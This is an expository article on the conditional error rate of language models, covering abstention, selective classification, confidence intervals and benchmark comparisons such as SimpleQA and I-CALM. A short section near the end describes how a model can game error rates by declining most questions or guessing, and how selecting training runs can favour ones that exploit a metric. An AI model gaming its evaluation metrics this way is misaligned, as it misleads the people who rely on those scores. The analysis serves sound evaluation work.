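# The conditional error rate of language models: how often a specific claim is wrong, and how to test a difference

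## Three possible outcomes and the rates computed from them

The conditional error rate of a language model is the share of its specific claims that are false. When someone asks a model a factual question, it may answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the example of asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is right, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know the answer to that question" declines to answer. The conditional error rate counts only the responses that name a player. An error rate over all questions also counts the "I don't know" responses, so it can fall simply because the model declines more often.

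A *specific assertion* is a response that gives a definite answer that someone can check. An *abstention* gives no specific answer. A *fabrication* is a false specific assertion that the model presents as fact, regardless of intent. Much of the literature uses "hallucination" instead, often more broadly to include any output unsupported by evidence.

### The rates as fractions of counts

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions. The model gets 126 right and 54 wrong and declines to answer the other 20, so it makes 180 specific assertions. R is the number right, W is the number wrong, D is the number declined, and N is their total.

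| Rate | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (R + W) / N | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| Accuracy | R / N | 126 / 200 = 63% |
| Overall error rate | W / N | 54 / 200 = 27% |
| Conditional error rate | W / (R + W) | 54 / 180 = 30% |

A question picked at random from the 200 has a 27% chance of getting a false answer from the model. If someone already has a specific answer and knows nothing else about it, the chance that it is false is 30%.

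Accuracy and the overall error rate do not add up to 100%, because abstentions make up the remaining 10%. If we know only that accuracy is 63%, the overall error rate could be anywhere from zero to 37%. The conditional error rate and the share of assertions that were right do add up to 100%, because both exclude abstentions. The model was right in 126 of its 180 assertions, or 70%, and wrong in the other 30%.

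Both error rates have the number of wrong assertions as their numerator, but the overall rate divides it by the 200 questions and the conditional rate divides it by the 180 assertions. The tester chooses the questions, but the number of assertions depends on the model. Another model given the same 200 questions might make 110 assertions, or 195, and on a different set of questions. A model that declines every question has an overall error rate of zero, but its conditional error rate is undefined because it has made no assertions.

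One identity ties the rates together:

overall error rate = coverage × conditional error rate

The overall error rate is the coverage multiplied by the conditional error rate, which in the example gives 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. This holds for any counts, because R + W cancels in (R + W)/N × W/(R + W) = W/N. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and the conditional error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, the overall rate cannot exceed the conditional rate. The two are equal when the model answers every question or gets none wrong. An overall rate of 27% on 200 questions could come from a model with 100% coverage that gets 27% of its answers wrong, or from a model with 27% coverage that gives 54 answers, all wrong.

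Some test sets include questions that nobody can answer or that a model should not answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, counts any answer to such a question as an error, so it adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the conditional error rate. The survey defines "reliable accuracy" as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions answered, so the conditional error rate is one minus reliable accuracy.

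### Where the measure comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Engineers who built machines to read printed characters had to decide what a machine should do with a smudged one. A machine that can refuse to read a character has a *reject option*. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to assign a loss to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong reading, 0.2 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading. If a character has a 30% chance of being misread, the expected loss is 0.3 for reading it and 0.2 for rejecting it, so the machine should reject it. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss from reading falls to 0.1, so the machine should read it.

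Chow also considered a version of the problem that fixes the rejection rate and minimises the error rate. The overall and conditional error rates then differ by a constant factor, so the same rule minimises both. The choice of denominator matters when systems reject different shares of their input.

By 1992 the conditional version was in use under the plain name "error rate". Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed character-reading systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They divided the number of wrong classifications a system had accepted by the total number it had accepted. Geist also read 10,000 images of handwritten digits and marked those he found ambiguous with a question mark. His error rate was 1.57% with the question marks counted as errors. Setting aside the question marks,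 which made up 1.22% of the images, lowered the rate to 0.35%, or about 35 mistakes in 9,878 readings. Geist and Wilkinson also show that rejecting answers at random does not change the error rate among the accepted ones.

The definitions now standard in machine learning come from work on *selective classification*, in which a program that sorts inputs into categories may refuse some of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a program as a pair (f, g). The function f assigns a category to the input X, and g decides whether to let that answer out; in the simplest case g(X) is 1 for "answer" and 0 for "reject". With Y as the true category and E for the average over all inputs that might come up,

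coverage: Φ = E[g(X)]

risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ

Here ℓ is the loss, or penalty. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the numerator of the risk is the probability that the program answers and is wrong, which is the overall error rate. Dividing it by the coverage Φ gives the conditional error rate. Multiplying both sides by Φ gives the identity above.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the conditional error rate "selective risk" and write the rejected case as "don't know". *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls it the "selective error rate" when answers are either right or wrong.

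El-Yaniv and Wiener, who study the trade-off between risk and coverage, note that a program that rejects every input has zero risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Their network classified 93.5% of validation images correctly when it had to answer every time. They then let it answer only above a confidence threshold, chosen to keep the selective risk under a target. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% of the test images and was wrong on 4.9% of those. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

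A target of this kind replaces Chow's costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the two approaches. With a target, the designer sets the highest tolerable selective risk and seeks the greatest coverage within it, instead of assigning a cost to each error and each rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer the target because in many applications nobody can state the costs sensibly, and they give the example of an autopilot disengaging.

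Information retrieval, the study of search systems, has a closely related measure called *precision*, the share of the documents a search returns that are relevant. Like one minus the conditional error rate, precision ignores whatever the system left out. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search returns. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) define two similar scores for language models. They liken "overall correct", the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly, to recall. They liken "correct given attempted", the percentage correct among the questions that the model attempted, to precision. In the example of 200 questions, these scores are 63% and 70%. Wei and colleagues call the resemblance inexact. One clear difference is that a search system selects among existing documents, whereas a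 language model writes the answer that is graded.

### SimpleQA

The two scores come from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that OpenAI released in October 2024. Its grading keeps the three outcomes separate, which makes it a natural reference point for the conditional error rate. The selective classifiers above have an explicit function g that rejects. A language model usually has no such part that a tester can inspect, so someone has to read each response to tell whether the model answered or abstained. In SimpleQA, a second language model does this by comparing each response with a reference answer and grading it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The conditional error rate is one minus the "correct given attempted" score.

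SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Wei and colleagues had human trainers write the questions and supply sources for the answers. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the original answer, and they kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. OpenAI attributed half of the disagreements to the third trainer or the automatic grader and half to faults in the questions, such as websites that contradict each other. It estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty.

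While writing a question for SimpleQA, the trainer saw the responses of four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. The set therefore leans towards questions that language models get wrong, especially models from 2024. A conditional error rate of 50% on SimpleQA does not mean that half of a model's factual claims in everyday use are false.

### Why a measured rate is only an estimate

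The 30% in the worked example describes 180 answers to 200 particular questions. The tester usually wants to know how often the model's specific claims are false on questions of this sort in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The *true rate* is the rate over that whole population. Another draw of 200 questions would contain a few more or a few fewer that the model gets wrong, so the measured rate would change even though the model had not.

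Not every tester needs this wider rate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the institute's guidance on AI evaluation, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the set from "generalized accuracy" on the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for the selection of the questions. Two models' accuracy or error rates may therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

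Results also vary by chance because language models commonly generate text partly at random. The same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer or an abstention on another. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimated rate. If the true conditional rate were 30%, sets of 180 independent assertions would contain 54 false ones on average, but the count would typically differ from 54 by about 6.1. Dividing that by 180 gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Four times as many assertions would only halve it, to 1.7 points. With 4,326 assertions, the number of questions in SimpleQA, it would be 0.7 points.

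A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval, as Miller gives it, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, here from about 23% to about 37%. The 95% describes the method, not this one interval. If testers repeatedly drew new samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance. Faulty reference answers, or questions unlike those that users ask, can shift the measured rate by more than the interval's margin, and a bigger sample of the same questions does not correct that.

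A *p-value* is used to test whether two rates differ. *The ASA Statement on p values* informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. Suppose a second language model, on a separate set of questions, also makes 180 assertions and gets 40 of them wrong, a conditional error rate of 22%. The summary is the gap of nearly 8 points between the two models' rates, and the specified statistical model is the assumption that their true rates are equal. The p-value is about 0.09, so under that assumption chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

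Many researchers conventionally call a difference *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value here is 0.09, so this difference is not significant by that convention. The calculation assumes that the two models have equal error rates, so 0.09 is not the probability that they do.

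## Why fewer fabrications need not mean more reliable claims

The overall error rate is coverage multiplied by the conditional error rate, so it falls when either factor falls. If a new model fabricates half as often as the old one, its claims may be more reliable, or it may make half as many claims and get the same share of them wrong. If the new model differs only in withholding some of the old model's claims, the remaining claims are more reliable only if the withheld ones were wrong more often.

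### Which withdrawn answers lower the conditional rate

Suppose a model makes A assertions, of which E are false, so its conditional error rate is E/A. A new prompt or a filter then makes it withdraw D of these assertions and say "I don't know" instead. Of the withdrawn assertions, E_D were false. All the other answers stay as they were. The model now makes A − D assertions, of which E − E_D are false, and its conditional rate has fallen if

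(E − E_D) / (A − D) < E / A

Both denominators are positive as long as the model still answers something. Multiplying by them gives A·E − A·E_D < A·E − D·E. The term A·E drops out, and the rest rearranges to

E_D / D > E / A

Withdrawing assertions lowers a model's error rate only if the withdrawn assertions were false more often than its assertions overall. The old error rate is a weighted average of the rates for the withdrawn and remaining assertions, so if the rate for the withdrawn ones is above that average, the rate for the rest must be below it.

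The overall error rate falls under a much weaker condition. It goes from E/N to (E − E_D)/N, so it falls if the model withdraws even one false assertion, whatever else it withdraws.

In the running example a model makes 180 assertions on 200 questions and gets 54 wrong. Suppose it now withdraws 40 of them.

| Wrong answers among the 40 withdrawn | Overall error rate | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|
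| Before any withdrawal | 54 / 200 = 27% | 54 / 180 = 30% |
| 24 (60%) | 30 / 200 = 15% | 30 / 140 = 21.4% |
| 12 (30%) | 42 / 200 = 21% | 42 / 140 = 30% |
| 6 (15%) | 48 / 200 = 24% | 48 / 140 = 34.3% |

The overall rate falls in every row. The conditional rate falls only if more than 30% of the withdrawn answers were wrong, because 30% is the error rate the model started with. If fewer than 30% were wrong, it rises. Abstention that falls more often on questions the model would have got wrong is *targeted abstention*. The size of the change follows from the same algebra:

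change in conditional rate = D/(A − D) × (E/A − E_D/D)

With 24 wrong answers among the 40, this is 40/140 × (0.30 − 0.60), a fall of 8.6 points.

An equivalent condition, often easier to measure, is that the model must withdraw a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a small undated project, measured both shares by giving nine open models 247 obscure factual questions, once with plain instructions and once with permission to leave the answer blank. With permission, the models left blank 17.4% of the questions they had answered wrongly and 9.5% of those they had answered correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.9 to 11.8 points, so the abstention was only weakly targeted at wrong answers. For a model that starts with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, these rates would cut the overall error rate from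 50% to 41.3%, but the conditional error rate only from 50% to 47.7%.

### Random abstention as a benchmark

Suppose the model chooses the D answers at random. On average, the share of false answers among those withdrawn is the same as in the full set, so E_D/D equals E/A in expectation and the conditional rate does not change. Geist and Wilkinson made this point about machines that read handwriting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that it also applies to language models, where withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any individual decision.

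Withdrawing answers at random leaves the conditional error rate unchanged only on average, so a small fall in the measured rate can be due to chance, especially in a small sample. If the model in the example withdraws 40 of its 180 answers at random, it removes 12 wrong ones on average, but that number typically varies by about 2.6 either way. The conditional rate after one such withdrawal would therefore typically be within about 2 points of 30%.

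Multiplying the old conditional error rate by the new coverage, both published figures, gives the overall error rate that random abstention would have produced. If the observed overall rate is below this benchmark, the conditional rate has fallen, and if it is above, the conditional rate has risen. In the example, coverage of 70% gives a benchmark of 0.70 × 30% = 21%.

A model's abstention rate is weak evidence of whether it abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. With the right answer among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The test then replaced the right option with a wrong one, so any answer other than abstaining was an error. Abstention rose for all eight models, but only by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage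 points, with a mean of about 5. After a correction for running several tests at once, the rise was statistically significant for two of the eight. This is a hard test of whether models abstain on the right questions, because a model may not detect that the right option is missing. Even so, abstention rates differed far more between models than they changed for any one model when the right answer was removed.

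### Published comparisons between models

Wei and colleagues' 2024 SimpleQA results show how much the two rates can differ. The models are now outdated, but the table reports all three outcomes for each. The last column below is calculated as the incorrect share divided by the share attempted.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect (overall error) | Conditional error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
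| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 88.7% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53.0% |

Claude 3 Opus gave a false answer to 36.9% of the questions and GPT-4o to 60.8%, a gap of 24 points. But Opus attempted only 60.4% of the questions, while GPT-4o attempted 99.0%. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rate was 36.9 / 60.4 = 61.1% for Opus and 60.8 / 99.0 = 61.4% for GPT-4o. This difference of 0.3 points is well within the range of chance error. Opus produced far fewer fabrications, but a specific claim from Opus was about as likely to be false as one from GPT-4o.

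If GPT-4o had discarded answers at random until it answered only 60.4% of the questions, as Opus did, it would have been right on about 23.3% of all questions and wrong on 37.1%. These figures are close to Opus's actual 23.5% and 36.9%. Opus may still have abstained selectively. It may have been less accurate than GPT-4o if both had answered every question, but declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong, so that the two effects cancelled. The table does not record what Opus would have answered on the questions it declined, so it cannot show whether this happened.

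Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 38.0% of attempted questions correctly, but their own columns give 38.2 / 99.0 = 38.6%. The printed figure is probably a slip, because their F-score of 38.4 follows from 38.6%, whereas 38.0% would give 38.1. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share correct among attempted questions and the share correct overall. Using the printed shares would put the gap between Opus and GPT-4o at 0.8 points.

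Claude 3 Haiku is a starker case. Its overall error rate of 19.6% is the second lowest of the eight models, but it attempted only about a quarter of the questions, and 19.6 / 24.7 = 79.4% of its answers were wrong. Claude 3 Sonnet has the lowest overall error rate and a conditional error rate of 77.2%. Ranking the models by overall error would put these two first, yet four of the other six gave more reliable answers than either.

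Fewer fabrications can also come with more reliable claims. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. OpenAI draws attention to the fall in errors from 75% to 26%. The conditional error rate, which counts only the questions a model answered, also fell, but by much less, from about 76% (75 / 99) to about 54% (26 / 48).

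If o4-mini had answered only 48% of the questions, chosen at random, its overall error rate would have been about 36%. Lower coverage alone would therefore explain about 39 of the 49 percentage points of improvement, and the remaining 10 reflect more reliable answers. The comparison still favours the newer model, which was right almost as often as o4-mini while answering half as many questions. If it had differed from o4-mini only by abstaining more often, it would have withheld 49 wrong answers for every 2 right ones.

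When two models answer the same share of questions correctly, the one with fewer wrong answers also has the lower conditional error rate, W/(R + W), because R is the same for both. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests descriptions of people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that fitted the entity in 38.8% of cases. Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30.0% of cases, against 58.7% for Gemma. The conditional error rates, again calculated from the reported figures, are about 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma.

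A more recent comparison runs in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a test on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score, the share right minus the share wrong, was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5. These facts are enough to work out the direction of the conditional rate, because

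conditional error rate = ½ × (1 − net score / coverage)

Coverage rose while the net score fell slightly, so both the overall and conditional error rates rose. But the drop in net score was within the error bars. If the true net score rose in proportion to coverage, the conditional error rate did not change.

### A monitor that mostly withheld at random, or worse

A comparison between different models reflects both how well each one answers and how well it chooses what to withhold. A cleaner test runs one model with and without a mechanism for abstaining. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, did this with *agents*, language models that call outside tools, in this case simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping services.

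Gurram's monitor is a small program that reads the agent's log. It replaces the agent's answer with an abstention if the tool calls have produced two errors or if the final answer contains a number that no tool returned. Each agent did the same tasks once without the monitor, as a control, and once with it. The wrong share in the table is the overall error rate, meaning the share of all tasks that got a wrong answer. The agents answered every task in the control run, so their conditional error rate there equals the overall rate.

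| Agent | Wrong share, control → monitor | Coverage with monitor | Wrong share expected from random abstention | Conditional error with monitor (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% → 32.8% | 66.5% | 37.1% | 49% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 39.2% → 38.5% | 97.2% | 38.1% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% → 31.3% | 44.7% | 24.7% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.0% → 37.0% | 73.0% | 32.9% | 51% |
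| Hermes-3-8B | 43.0% → 39.0% | 86.7% | 37.3% | 45% |

The share of tasks answered incorrectly fell for every agent. For the agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 55.3% to 31.3% of 300 tasks. But that agent now answered only 134 tasks and got about 94 of them wrong, so its error rate among answered tasks rose from 55.3% to about 70%.

An abstention counts as "not wrong", so any abstention tends to lower the share of tasks with a wrong answer. The fair comparison is therefore Gurram's benchmark, random abstention at the same coverage. On Qwen2.5-7B, random abstention would have left 24.7% of tasks with a wrong answer, while the monitor left 31.3%. The control run got 55% of all tasks wrong, but only 45% of those on which the monitor abstained. E_D/D was therefore below E/A, which means the monitor was more likely to withhold a right answer than a wrong one.

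The monitor also did worse than random abstention on Qwen2.5-14B, by a few points, and on Hermes-3-8B, by less than 2 points. It hardly ever acted on Gemini-2.0-Flash, because that agent seldom used its tools. It beat random abstention only on GPT-4o-mini, with 32.8% against 37.1%. Even there, about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing well when to abstain, and the rest came from the number of abstentions. On that agent, the control answer was wrong 85% of the time when the monitor abstained after repeated tool errors, but only 24% of the time when it abstained because of an unsupported number. The second figure was low partly because the rule wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

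These results depend on how Gurram identified wrong answers, and for most of the agents the method was poor. The stored reference texts describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and do not contain the correct answer. A simple heuristic accepts an answer if it shares certain words or opening characters with the reference. On 100 runs that three people had also labelled, the heuristic agreed with the majority no better than chance. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Hermes-3-8B depend entirely on this heuristic, as do the GPT-4o-mini figures in the table. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, Gurram used another language model to judge the answers against the same reference texts. The Qwen2.5-7B case therefore shows that the two rates can move in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence about how often that agent's answers were false.

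Gurram had complete logs for GPT-4o-mini and could apply a stricter check. A program recomputed what the tools should have returned and compared this with the agent's calls and its final answer. The control run was wrong on 331 (70%) of the 475 tasks that allowed such a check. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks, 100 of which the control run had got wrong. Abstaining on the same number at random would have caught about 130 errors, so the better labels reversed the only favourable result in the table.

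Part of the shortfall may be noise, because the control and monitor runs were separate and two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini differ on about 15% of their right-or-wrong labels. Gurram concludes only that the result does not support the claim that the monitor picks out wrong answers. In earlier versions of the paper, Gurram claimed that the monitor reduced hallucination on every tool-calling model, but has withdrawn that claim because the reduction came from the number of abstentions.

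### Asking for the answer that the model withheld

A separate control run is a noisy way to find out how a model would have answered. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model directly. The model may first answer or abstain, and if it abstains, it must then give its best guess. A grader can therefore mark an answer to every question right or wrong. The share of wrong answers over all questions is the *forced-answer error rate*.

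With these extra answers Zong and colleagues compute three quantities:

- *Error capture* is the share of all wrong answers that the model withheld in the first stage.
- *Correct-answer retention* is the share of all right answers that it gave in the first stage.
- The index J is error capture plus correct-answer retention, minus one.

An ideal model withholds every wrong answer and gives every right one, so both shares are 100% and J is 1. A model that abstains at random on 40% of questions withholds about 40% of its wrong answers and gives about 60% of its right ones, so J is about 0. If J is negative, the model withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

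J is above zero exactly when abstention has brought the conditional error rate below the forced-answer rate. To see why, write f for the forced-answer rate, c for coverage, K for error capture and T for correct-answer retention. Wrong answers make up a share f of all questions, and the model gives a fraction 1 − K of them in the first stage. Right answers make up 1 − f, and it gives a fraction T of those. Therefore

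c = f(1 − K) + (1 − f)T

conditional error rate = f(1 − K) / c

The conditional rate is below f when 1 − K is smaller than c. By the first equation, c is a weighted average of 1 − K and T, so it exceeds 1 − K exactly when T does. And T > 1 − K is the same statement as K + T − 1 > 0, which is J > 0. The argument needs some right and some wrong answers, and a model that answers at least one question. Carrying the algebra through gives the size of the improvement as well:

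conditional error rate = f − f(1 − f) × J / c

I-CALM is a prompt intended to target abstention at questions the model would otherwise get wrong. It tells the model to state its confidence, lists imaginary payoffs (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), and adds five principles about truthfulness and evidence. Zong and colleagues tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. They compared it with a prompt that tells the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with two thresholds that keep only the highest-confidence answers, one based on the model's stated confidence and the other on the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. They set both thresholds to match I-CALM's coverage. The final column is calculated from the other figures.

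| Model and method | Coverage | Conditional error | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | J | Forced-answer error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" prompt | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini, stated-confidence threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 | 55% |
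| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, "I don't know" prompt | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.306 | 43% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, stated-confidence threshold | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.328 | 44% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.380 | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, "I don't know" prompt | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.006 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, stated-confidence threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.275 | 70% |
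| Llama-3-8B, word-probability threshold | 44.7% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 54.7% | 0.148 | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 | 73% |

With I-CALM, all three models had a conditional error rate well below their error rate when forced to answer: 35.5% versus about 55% for GPT-5 mini, 32.2% versus 46% for Gemini, and 51.5% versus 73% for Llama. Gurram's monitor also reduced the number of false answers, but its abstentions mainly replaced answers that would have been wrong.

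I-CALM's advantage over simpler methods is less consistent. On GPT-5 mini, the stated-confidence threshold did better than I-CALM at the same coverage. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves J by an average of 28.7% over this baseline. The three relative changes behind that average work out at about −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of it comes from Llama.

J and the conditional rate agree on whether abstention helped, but they can rank two methods differently. The "I don't know" prompt gave GPT-5 mini a lower conditional rate than I-CALM did (22.0% against 35.5%), but also a lower J. With that prompt, the model answered 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the right answers. The formula divides J by coverage, so a modest J produces a large fall in the conditional rate when the model answers few questions. The same thing happened when Zong and colleagues removed the request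 for stated confidence from I-CALM. On GPT-5 mini, coverage fell from 56% to 25% and the conditional rate from 36% to 26%, while J fell from 0.44 to 0.30.

The method assumes that a forced guess is the answer the model would otherwise have given. A model that has just said "I don't know" might guess carelessly, which would inflate the number of errors that abstaining appears to have prevented. A plain prompt that doesn't mention abstaining offers a rough check, since the models then answered at least 96% of the questions. With that prompt, their conditional error rates were 53.3% for GPT-5 mini, 44.4% for Gemini and 68.3% for Llama. The forced-answer error rates under I-CALM are one or two points higher for the first two models but about 5 points higher for Llama, so J may make I-CALM look somewhat better than it is for Llama. Llama's conditional error rate of 51.5% under I-CALM does not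 depend on any guesses, and it is far below the 68.3% under the plain prompt.

### When the answers change as well

The derivation held the remaining answers fixed. Training a model to abstain usually changes them too: the model gets some questions right that it used to get wrong, and the reverse. Zhang and colleagues extend the algebra to this case. They start from a model that answers every question with error rate r₀, and compare it with a later version that has coverage c:

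conditional error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the number of answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, all divided by the number of questions the new version answers. G_dis is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer, which is E_D/D from the derivation above. If G_ans is zero, the conditional rate falls below r₀ exactly when G_dis exceeds r₀, which is the earlier condition.

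If the original model gets 80 of 200 questions wrong, r₀ is 40%. After training it abstains on 50, of which it had previously gotten 35 wrong, so G_dis is 70%. Among the 150 questions it still answers, it corrects 12 old errors and makes 3 new ones, so G_ans is (12 − 3)/150, or 6%. The formula gives an error rate on the answered questions of 53.3% − 6% − 23.3% = 24%. Counting directly gives the same rate, since 80 − 35 − 9 leaves 36 wrong answers out of 150.

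Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. Across three small open models and three question sets, they compared TruthRL with the same models without this training, using a confidence threshold to match its coverage. The better-performing threshold was based on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies across a model's repeated answers to the same question. The conditional error rate averaged 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.3% for this threshold.

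TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1%, not from better abstention. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions replaced a wrong answer, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. Two other methods that train models to abstain, R-Tuning and UCPO, had higher average conditional error rates than the same simple threshold set to match each method's coverage. R-Tuning's rate was 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the threshold, and UCPO's was 32.0%, compared with 24.6%.

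## Choosing the rate that answers the question asked

Someone who has one specific answer from a model needs the conditional error rate, because the questions the model declined don't affect whether that answer is wrong. In the running example, the conditional rate is 30%, and the overall rate of 27% understates the risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical example of a patient who wants to know how likely a system's diagnosis is to be wrong, given that the system has accepted it.

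The operator of a service that receives a thousand questions a day needs the overall error rate. The model in the example would give users 270 false statements a day. Suppose a replacement answers only half of the questions and gets 34% of those answers wrong. Its conditional rate is worse, but it produces only 170 false statements a day. It also produces 330 right answers instead of 630, so the operator has to weigh 100 fewer false statements against 300 fewer right answers.

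Traub and colleagues draw the same distinction for classifiers, calling the conditional rate "selective risk" and the overall rate "generalised risk". They recommend generalised risk for judging a whole system because it covers every case that enters the system, including those it rejects.

Accuracy is the rate to use for measuring a model's knowledge, since only a right answer demonstrates knowledge. But it is a fair measure only if the model answers every question, because a model can abstain on questions it could have answered correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. With a prompt that prohibited abstaining, the order reversed, and GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right while o4-mini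 got 20.2%.

### Ways to game each rate

A model can get an overall error rate of 0% by declining every question. To game the conditional error rate, it has to answer a few easy questions and decline the rest. If the model in the example answered only the 10 questions it was most confident about and got them all right, its conditional error rate would be 0% at a coverage of 5%.

Scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. Suppose the model guesses on the 20 questions it used to decline and gets 2 of them right. Its accuracy rises from 63% to 64%, but its overall error rate rises from 27% to 36% and its conditional error rate from 30% to 36%. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

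This can happen without any developer intending it, because picking the best of several training runs by one of these rates favours whichever run happens to exploit that rate.

### Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate"

One widely published figure is neither of the two error rates. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, runs AA-Omniscience, the test used in Anthropic's system card. A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define

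hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer fully correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. In the running example it is 54 / (54 + 20) = 73%, although only 30% of the model's claims are false.

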